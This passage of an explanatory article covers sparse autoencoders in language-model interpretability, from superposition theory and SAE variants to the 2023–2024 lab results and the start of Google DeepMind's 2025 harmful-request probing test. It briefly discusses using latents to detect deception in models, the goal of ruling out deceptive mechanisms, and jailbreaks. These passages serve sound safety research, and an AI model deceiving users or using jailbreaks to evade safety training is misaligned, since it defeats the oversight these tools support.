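# The rise of sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to deprioritise them

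## How sparse autoencoders work and why researchers wanted them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. They became one of the field's leading methods in 2023 and 2024, after Anthropic and an independent group published interpretable results from small language models. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs, which had performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Anthropic continued working on related methods.

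### Activations and polysemantic neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small models whose activations held 512 and 1,024 numbers. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

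A neuron is one position in the list, and the obvious way to interpret a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. This works for some neurons in image-recognition networks, which respond to curves and little else. In language models, however, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are hard to interpret because a researcher who sees that this neuron is active can't tell from that alone which of the four kinds of text the model is processing.

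### The superposition hypothesis

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Others had speculated about it before, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it a theory and produced it in small networks. They start from the observation that networks often represent concepts as directions. In word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" famously lands near "queen". The concepts that a model represents in this way are its features. (Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions of "feature" and declined to commit to any of them.)

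A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these almost-perpendicular directions to store more features than they have neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that polysemantic neurons then follow from the pigeonhole principle, because features that outnumber neurons cannot each have a neuron of their own.

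Because the directions overlap slightly, features interfere with each other, and one active feature looks like a faint trace of many others. The interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few tokens. Many features of language plausibly are sparse. Elhage and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King, who has nothing to do with most tokens.

The central experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" trained tiny networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without a nonlinear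 last step never stored more features than they had dimensions.

Superposition does happen, at least in toy networks whose features the experimenters chose, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that real models use superposition, because they can arise without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features are stored on two neurons and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

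Bricken and colleagues found that training can produce polysemantic neurons even without overlapping directions. A network might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token correctly but splits its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

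*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, left open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. A more direct challenge followed in 2026.

### Dictionary learning before 2023

If the hypothesis holds, interpreting a model means finding its feature directions. Principal component analysis, the standard way to look for structure in such data, cannot do this because it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Researchers can instead use dictionary learning, a family of methods that represent each data point as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection called the dictionary. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed the idea in the 1990s to model how the brain processes natural images.

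Researchers also applied dictionary learning to language before the SAE boom. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) traces this work to two papers. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used dictionary learning on word embeddings in 2018 to separate the different senses of ambiguous words. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it in 2021 to the activations of a language model, across all layers at once. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known underlying directions and recovered those directions. Cunningham and colleagues built on that report.

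Anthropic arrived at SAEs partly by elimination. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up when the neurons stayed polysemantic, for the reason the four-feature example illustrates. They also tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms before deliberately choosing a weaker one. An SAE can train on billions of activations, and they also worried that the classic algorithms might be too strong. Finding which sparse combination of directions produced an activation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the model is certainly not solving that problem at every layer. A powerful solver might therefore find features that the model itself can't access, whereas an SAE does roughly the kind of computation that one layer of the model does.

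### The algorithm

An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation. Each entry in the list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the decoder. Many papers also call latents "features", which can be confusing because "feature" also means something that the model supposedly represents, and the latents an SAE learns are not guaranteed to match those.

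For an activation x, the version that Bricken and colleagues used works like this:

1. Subtract a fixed offset, b_d, from x.
2. For each latent, take the dot product of the result with that latent's encoder direction, which measures how far the activation points that way, and add a bias.
3. Apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives the latent's value, f_i.
4. Multiply each latent's decoder direction by f_i, add everything up, and add b_d back. The total is the rebuilt activation, x̂.

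In symbols, f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d, where W_e holds the encoder directions, b_e the biases and W_d the decoder directions. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

||x − x̂||² + λ Σ|f_i|

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the data in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues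 prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

The training loss rewards sparsity but doesn't measure whether latents are interpretable. Researchers assume that sparse latents will also be interpretable, and Sharkey and colleagues list this assumption among the method's weak points. To find out what a latent represents, researchers look at the text on which it is active. Since a dictionary may hold many thousands of latents, they usually have a language model do this. The model writes a description from some examples, then uses it to predict the latent's values on other text. The correlation between the predicted and actual values is the latent's interpretability score.

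### A worked example

An example with two dimensions and three features can show the method both succeeding and failing. The features point along (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The encoder and decoder use these same directions, with no bias. Shi and colleagues analyse this arrangement, which toy networks also learn on their own in training.

Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero. That leaves latents of (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The reconstruction is exact, even though three features share two dimensions.

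If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activation is their sum, (1/2, √3/2). The dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns (1/4, √3/4), which has the right direction but half the right length. The SAE has identified the correct two features but halved their strengths, because each feature's arrow points partly against the other's. The dictionary is fine, since latents of (1, 1, 0) would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but the encoder's single step is too simple to find those latents.

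When all three features are active at equal strength, their arrows cancel to (0, 0). The activation is also (0, 0) when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more will be active together on about 0.03% of tokens. If each is active on 30%, that rises to about 22%. The method therefore needs features that are rarely active together. Even features that are rare individually may not meet this condition, because related concepts tend to appear in the same places in real text.

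### L0 and reconstruction error

Researchers usually describe an SAE's performance with two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the example, one latent is active for the activation with one feature and two for the activation with two, so L0 is 1.5. Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, x − x̂, normally reported as a mean squared error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) divide the mean squared error by the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that constant guess. They also put the rebuilt activation back into the language model and measure how much worse its next-token predictions get. This test can reveal small errors that damage something the model relies on.

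Lowering L0 tends to raise reconstruction error, so papers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. This comparison is convenient but can be misleading. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. L0 would then be 1 and the error would be zero, but the dictionary would explain nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues argue more generally that such measures are easy to optimise and that improving them does not necessarily lead to a better understanding of the model.

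### TopK and JumpReLU

Much of the engineering after 2023 addressed a flaw in the L1 penalty. Ideally the penalty would count active latents, but a count changes in whole steps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The original SAE therefore uses the sum of the latents' sizes instead, which penalises latents for being strong as well as for being active. For the earlier activation (2, 0), with λ = 0.4, a latent of 2 reconstructs the activation exactly and has a penalty of 0.8. A latent of 1.8 leaves a squared error of 0.04 and has a penalty of 0.72, for a lower total of 0.76. Training therefore favours the less accurate value, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

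Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. Researchers can therefore set L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces the L0 they want. TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and the gap widened as the dictionaries grew. One drawback is that the number of latents is fixed, so a comma gets as many as a dense legal phrase. A later variant, BatchTopK, relaxes this constraint. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as keeping the largest values across a whole batch of tokens during training, so that some tokens can use more latents than others, and using a fixed threshold afterward.

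*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced JumpReLU, which also uses a threshold. Suppose a latent has a value of 2.0 when its feature is present and 0.1 on other tokens because of interference. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.3 removes the 0.1 but also reduces the 2.0 to 1.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes the 0.1 and leaves the 2.0 unchanged. The jump is awkward to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate slope where the true one is missing or useless. The same approximation lets them penalise L0 itself, which avoids shrinkage. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, their SAEs had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity than TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, another recent design.

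### Linear probes and steering vectors

Older tools that needed much less compute could do some of the same jobs. One was the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations using labelled examples. To build a probe that detects basketball players' names, they run the model on a few hundred names, record the activation at the last token of each, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the activations. This gives a single direction and a cutoff, so scoring a new activation takes one dot product.

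Probes need labels, and somebody has to think of the property first. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The information may also be present when the score is bad. Shi and colleagues analyse two features stored as opposite directions on a single line. No linear readout can explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are, but a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as they become rarer. An SAE could therefore, in principle, pick up something that a probe misses.

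A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. One simple way to compute it is to take the average activation over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. In the two-dimensional example, adding (2, 0) to an empty activation switches on the first feature.

An SAE latent can do the work of both a probe and a steering vector, since its value can serve as a detector and its decoder direction can be used for steering. Probes and steering vectors are simpler methods, so they are the obvious baselines for SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted in their March 2025 research update that one would expect probes to outperform SAEs on data like the probes' training data, because probes get labels and SAEs do not. The case for SAEs therefore had to rest on something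 other than beating probes on such data.

### What researchers hoped for

There were at least three hopes, and people did not always keep them apart. They demand very different things of a dictionary.

The most modest reason researchers wanted SAEs was discovery. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks where a concept is the input from tasks where it is the output. A probe is enough for "Does this text mention dogs?", where the concept is known in advance, but it can't help with "Which concepts predict whether people click on a headline?" until someone has guessed the answer. An SAE supplies a long list of candidates without being told what to look for, and even a list with large gaps can contain something nobody had thought of.

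A stronger hope was that latents would correspond one-to-one with the concepts the model really uses. Smith and colleagues describe this as the hope that latents capture "some canonical set of true concepts inside the model". If they did, a detector built on one or a few latents should respond to the concept itself rather than to quirks of the examples a researcher had collected, so it should work better on unfamiliar data. This requires far more than discovery does, because the model must have such concepts and the SAE must find them without blurring or splitting them. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are in any deep sense composed of features, though they took some encouragement from finding similar features in different models.

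The most ambitious hope was to decompose a model completely, an aim called "enumerative safety". Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing cannot give that assurance, since no test covers every situation. But if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could begin to argue that it lacks certain kinds of mechanisms, including kinds nobody had thought to test for. This is a large part of why Anthropic cared so much about superposition, which is a direct obstacle to making such a list. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* presents work on superposition as the foundation for the company's wider aims in interpretability.

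This purpose requires a complete list of features. An unlisted feature could sit in whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error, a nuisance for the other two purposes, undermines the argument here. Nobody knows how many features there are, either. Elhage and colleagues expected that a serious attempt on a large model might need a dictionary at least a thousand times larger than the number of neurons, fitted to billions of tokens. They also noted that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of themselves, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. A complete list would need an entry for each of these people.

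## The 2023 demonstrations and the 2024 scale-up

In autumn 2023 two groups showed, within weeks of each other, that SAEs could find readable latents in real language models, though the models were tiny even by 2023 standards. During 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the method to much larger models.

### Small Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues, who worked mostly at small non-profit and independent groups, published their paper in September 2023. They trained SAEs on activations from the residual stream of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a model adds its output. A training run used 5 to 50 million activations and finished in under an hour on a single graphics card.

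For the interpretability scores, GPT-4 described each latent from five text fragments that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's values on ten more, half of them strongly activating and half random. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. The latent that scored 0.57 responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some other nouns, so a latent could score well without representing a single concept.

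They compared these scores with those of four other sets of directions: the activation's individual dimensions, random directions, principal components, and the output of independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for separating mixed signals. In the early layers the SAE latents scored far higher than all four, but the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer barely higher than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues thought that SAEs might work less well in late layers, but that the scoring might also be at fault. It relies on descriptions of the text that activates a latent, and late latents may be easier to describe by the words they make the model predict.

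The latents scored higher than individual positions in the residual stream, but this was an easy test. Those positions scored no better than random directions, and there is little reason to expect each one to mean anything. A comparison with neurons has to use the MLP, the part of each layer that contains them. Many latents there were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were "dead", meaning that they did not activate on any text.

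The causal test used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place, recorded its latents, and copied some of them into the first run. If the copied latents represent the name, the model's predictions should move towards "Vanessa". Shifting the predictions took fewer copied SAE latents than principal components, and smaller changes to the activations. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity. The sparsest dictionaries could not shift the predictions completely because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

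When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which showed how much the SAE had missed. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. They also varied the sparsity penalty and found that reconstruction error changed smoothly, so no setting stood out as the natural choice. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, which weakens the hope that SAEs would find a model's one true set of concepts.

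### A one-layer model at Anthropic

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model in much more detail. It had one layer with 512 neurons, and they called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. They excluded 168 of its latents that were dead and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

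One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which its value was above 5. No neuron was as specific to Arabic. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the continuation shifted towards Arabic. In a second model, trained from a different random start, they found a latent whose values had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

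These tests matter because an SAE is trained only on the model's activations, not on what the model does with them afterwards. A latent could therefore reflect a pattern in the text that the model ignores, and the tests ruled this out for the Arabic latent. But Bricken and colleagues had chosen that latent, along with those for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as text), because a simple program can recognise such text, and they acknowledged that these examples were cherry-picked.

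"Towards Monosemanticity" used scores to assess the typical latent. One author rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at samples from the whole range of activation values, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if one looks only at their strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. He rated only 162 latents and neurons, but an automated test with Anthropic's model Claude on a larger sample gave a consistent result. In another test, Claude judged from a description which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

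Bricken and colleagues were least sure how much of the model they had explained. Replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstructions increased prediction loss by 21% as much as setting the activations to zero, so the dictionary recovered 79% of what the neurons contribute. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They advised treating both figures with considerable caution, because they expected each further gain to require more and more latents and some latents were not cleanly interpretable.

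They also ran a control that later work made important, training an SAE on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. They found latents for single tokens, along with others that seemed to fire on arbitrary bits of text. They concluded that the structure in their main dictionary came from the model's training and not just from the text. They based this conclusion on people's readings of the latents. Automated scores may not support it, given the finding stated in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Transformers are the type of network that language models use.

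### The scale-up

Neither 2023 paper showed that SAEs would work on a model that people used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, and Gao and colleagues applied them to GPT-4. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) applied them to the open Gemma 2 models and covered far more layers.

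| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Published | May 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Layers covered | One, in the middle | One, five-sixths of the way through | All in the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, a few in the one with 27 billion |
| Latents per dictionary | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Up to 16 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
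| Public release | Pages for browsing latents | Code, dictionaries for the small model GPT-2, and a viewer for GPT-4 latents | All dictionaries |

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known latent from this period came from the largest Claude dictionary. Nearly all of this latent's strongest responses were to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text.

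To steer the model with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the researchers split each token's activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. They set the latent to ten times its highest observed value, rebuilt the activation with that change, added the error back, and let the model continue. Claude then began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Values around a hundred times the maximum usually made the model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

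The demonstration was easy to understand, and it also supported Templeton and colleagues' interpretation of the latent. They had worked out its meaning only from text on which it was active, yet steering with it worked in conversations where it was not. A latent for errors in code gave a similar result. When they raised it, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they set it to a negative value on code that contained a bug, Claude predicted the output that the corrected code would have given.

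Other latents responded to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. These attracted attention, but a model trained on many novels and news stories would be expected to represent the concept of lying. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into such latents and wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million in use. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

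Whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended on how common the concept was in the training text. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens gets its own latent only in a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The model can still represent a rarer concept through a combination of broader latents, much as "large city" and "in New York state" together nearly pick out New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of features, and that getting one with existing methods would take much more compute than training Claude had. This was a serious problem for anyone who hoped to list all of a model's features to show that it lacks some dangerous mechanism.

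### GPT-4

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' larger SAEs died. To prevent this, they initialised each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of latents were dead in their 16-million-latent dictionary, which they trained on 40 billion tokens.

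They also found that reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries grew. For GPT-4 they fitted this formula, in which n is the number of latents in the dictionary and k the number active on each token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents, going from 1 million to 16 million latents lowers the error from about 0.36 to about 0.30, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. The formula's second term doesn't depend on the number of latents. At k = 32 it is about 0.20, so according to the formula no dictionary, however large, could get the error below that. Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether to expect such a floor, and suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure that SAEs do not capture. The formula holds only when k is small, and extending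 it to an infinite dictionary is speculative, but it suggests that size alone would not remove the error.

An error of this size made GPT-4's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used. That measure compares the reconstruction with setting the residual stream to zero, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred the comparison with compute.

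Gao and colleagues were also sceptical about interpretability scores. If a latent responds to "stop" only in "don't stop" and "can't stop", the description "the word stop" would still score well under the usual method, because it covers every case where the latent is active and few test fragments contain "stop" anywhere else. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. They reported that many of the activating examples they looked at, especially for GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning, and hoped that better techniques and larger dictionaries would fix this.

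### Gated SAEs, JumpReLU and Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's first contributions were new SAE designs. The original encoder selects the active latents and estimates their strengths in one step. The Gated SAE separates these operations, so the sparsity penalty can act on the selection without shrinking the strengths. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Gated SAEs traded off reconstruction against sparsity about as well as TopK SAEs of the same size. DeepMind's next design, JumpReLU, became the basis for Gemma Scope.

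Lieberum and colleagues wanted to make SAEs available to researchers who could not afford to train them. Training a single SAE on a small model takes little compute, but following a computation through a large model requires SAEs at every layer. They trained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Together these have more than 30 million latents, many of them probably duplicates. The project used over 20% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes).

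Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity. Errors in the residual stream hurt the model's predictions more than errors in the output of a single part of a layer, presumably because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, perhaps because their training text was mostly English.

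Human raters judged the interpretability of latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, and language models tried to predict the latents' values from descriptions. The three designs scored almost the same on both tests, although they differed in reconstruction error at a given L0. Better reconstruction had therefore not made latents noticeably easier to understand. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to measure the quality of an SAE.

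### Why SAEs caught on

The method was easy to adopt. Anyone who had trained a neural network could follow its few steps, and an SAE for a small model could be trained in an afternoon on one graphics card. Bricken and colleagues also gave advice on training, and Gao and colleagues released their code.

The results were also appealing to browse. Anthropic's pages let readers pick any latent and see the text that activated it, and latents such as those for DNA or the Golden Gate Bridge were easy to understand. Readers could find many that made sense within ten minutes, which was persuasive but gave little evidence about what was missing from the dictionary. Steering added a result that people outside the field could appreciate.

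From 2024, researchers could use Gemma Scope's SAEs instead of training their own. The release came with a licence that permitted almost any use and an online demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Google continued to release SAEs after its team's change of direction became public in March 2025, or at least in the same year. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a 2025 release with SAEs and transcoders (related models that predict a layer's output from its input) for every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

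Perhaps most important for a young field, researchers now had a convenient metric to improve, reconstruction error at a given L0. Bricken and colleagues had found no satisfactory measure of success, so they combined several measures with their own reading of the latents. Now a researcher could change the activation function or the penalty, train on an open model, and publish a paper if the new error curve was lower than the old one. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all lowered the curve within a year. This was real engineering progress, but the Gemma ratings suggest that much of it did not make the latents easier for people to interpret.

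### Promises and doubts in 2024

By spring 2024 some researchers saw SAEs as the first stage of a plan to understand entire networks. After improving SAEs, they would build "decompiled" networks, versions of a model that compute with latents instead of neurons. They would then group the latents into circuits, sets of parts that together perform some function, and have AI systems write the descriptions, refining each one in light of its neighbours. The optimistic timetable was around two years.

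The expected benefits were large. Evaluators could look for inputs that activate latents for deception, including ones that ordinary testing would miss. They might predict from a model's knowledge that it could carry out a cyberattack, before anyone had got it to do so. Developers might even be expected to publish a decompiled version of every large model for auditors to read.

It was reasonable to start with SAEs because they needed no labels, could run on enormous amounts of data, and seemed to give cleaner parts than neurons or principal components. Supporters knew that sparsity was only a stand-in for interpretability and that a better method might turn up. They argued that researchers learn about networks by using the best tool available, even if it is flawed.

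Critics doubted that the tool was good enough to build on, partly because of scale. A full explanation of a 10-terabyte model might also take up about 10 terabytes, or some 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might make it 100 times shorter, but that would still leave 100,000 books. Supporters replied that AI systems could do most of the reading, and that a check for deception might need only a tiny fraction of the network. The reply works if researchers can find the relevant part without first understanding the rest, but nobody had shown that they could.

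Another objection was that a sparse description is not necessarily a short one, because an SAE describes each activation with fewer parts but draws them from a much larger dictionary and loses some information. Defenders of SAEs replied that the relevant measure is the number of parts needed to describe what a network does on each input, not the size of the dictionary. This reply works only if the dictionary doesn't grow so large that it memorises the inputs, and the two sides never agreed on how to measure the total length of the description.

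In the sharpest challenge, sceptics said they would bet that modest improvements to SAEs would not produce short, understandable explanations that kept more than 75% of a model component's performance, measured by the training compute needed to match it. The GPT-4 result that soon followed was 10%, even using the latents' exact values. Replacing those values with written explanations would presumably lose more. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the bet concerned single components and GPT-4's score was for the whole model with one layer replaced. The sceptics also suggested finding a practical task on which SAEs clearly worked well enough before building further stages on top of them.

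### Comparisons with simpler methods

By the end of 2024 there was good evidence that SAE latents were easier to interpret than neurons and that at least some of them affected what models did. There was much less evidence that they were useful. The early comparisons were mostly with neurons, random directions, principal components or other SAEs. Few included linear probes or steering vectors, which are what someone would normally use to detect harmful requests or change a model's behaviour.

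Templeton and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They took seven cases in which steering with a latent had worked and built a steering vector for each from the difference between a few examples with and without the concept, often just one or two of each. The steering vector worked as well in two cases. In the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent gave useful results.

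The SAEs' apparent win came from a test that heavily favoured them. It included only cases where the latent was already known to work, so steering vectors could at best tie. The latents also came from an SAE trained on a huge amount of text, while the steering vectors were built from a handful of examples. Templeton and colleagues noted that researchers may often have more examples, in which case steering vectors might do as well or better, and they left a rigorous comparison to future work. They expected latents to be most valuable for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

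Gao and colleagues tested detection on 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the language or sentiment of a text. For each task they picked the single latent that gave the best predictions, and found that latents did better than single positions in the activation. This showed that an SAE had gathered useful information into individual latents. It did not show whether they beat a normal probe, which uses all the positions at once, and a researcher choosing a detector would want to know that.

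Researchers knew about the gap. Gemma Scope came with a list of open problems by Neel Nanda, one of the project's leaders. The problems included detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and comparing latents with steering vectors, under a heading that included the words "fair baselines". Nanda also asked whether SAEs "really find the 'true' concepts in a model". DeepMind's team later compared SAEs with baselines itself, and seven months after releasing Gemma Scope it announced that it was moving away from fundamental SAE research.

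## Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test and its March 2025 decision

By early 2025 the DeepMind team had put a great deal of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they were worth it. This was hard to judge because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. The latents clearly had more structure than chance would produce, but typing an ordinary sentence into Neuronpedia showed that many of the active latents had no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, they should already let researchers do something that was difficult without them. They therefore compared SAEs with a strong baseline on a downstream task, meaning one whose success can be defined without mentioning interpretability.

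The Google DeepMind team chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Other people cared about this task, the results were easy to measure, and the team thought SAEs might do better than other methods. If SAEs did worse, researchers could still use the task to measure later improvements.

### The prediction

The hoped-for advantage was better generalisation. A probe that separates its training examples may have learned to recognise harm, or it may rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in one collection of data but not elsewhere. For example, if none of the harmful prompts in a collection contains a question mark, a probe can do well by checking for question marks. It will also do well on new prompts from the same collection, so an ordinary test won't reveal the problem, but a test on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data,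 can.

A normal linear probe is dense: it uses every number in the activation, so it can rely on many small cues, some of them spurious. A sparse probe uses only one or a few latents. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that a good SAE would have latents for them. A sparse probe should then pick out these latents and ignore the rest, so the team thought it might beat a dense probe on OOD data.

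### The data and the probes

The test used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes used activations from layer 20, where they worked most reliably. Labels reflected the user's intent, so a harmful request was still labelled harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

| | Training and validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (harmless prompts) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
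| Jailbreaks added to harmful prompts | Four | Two others |
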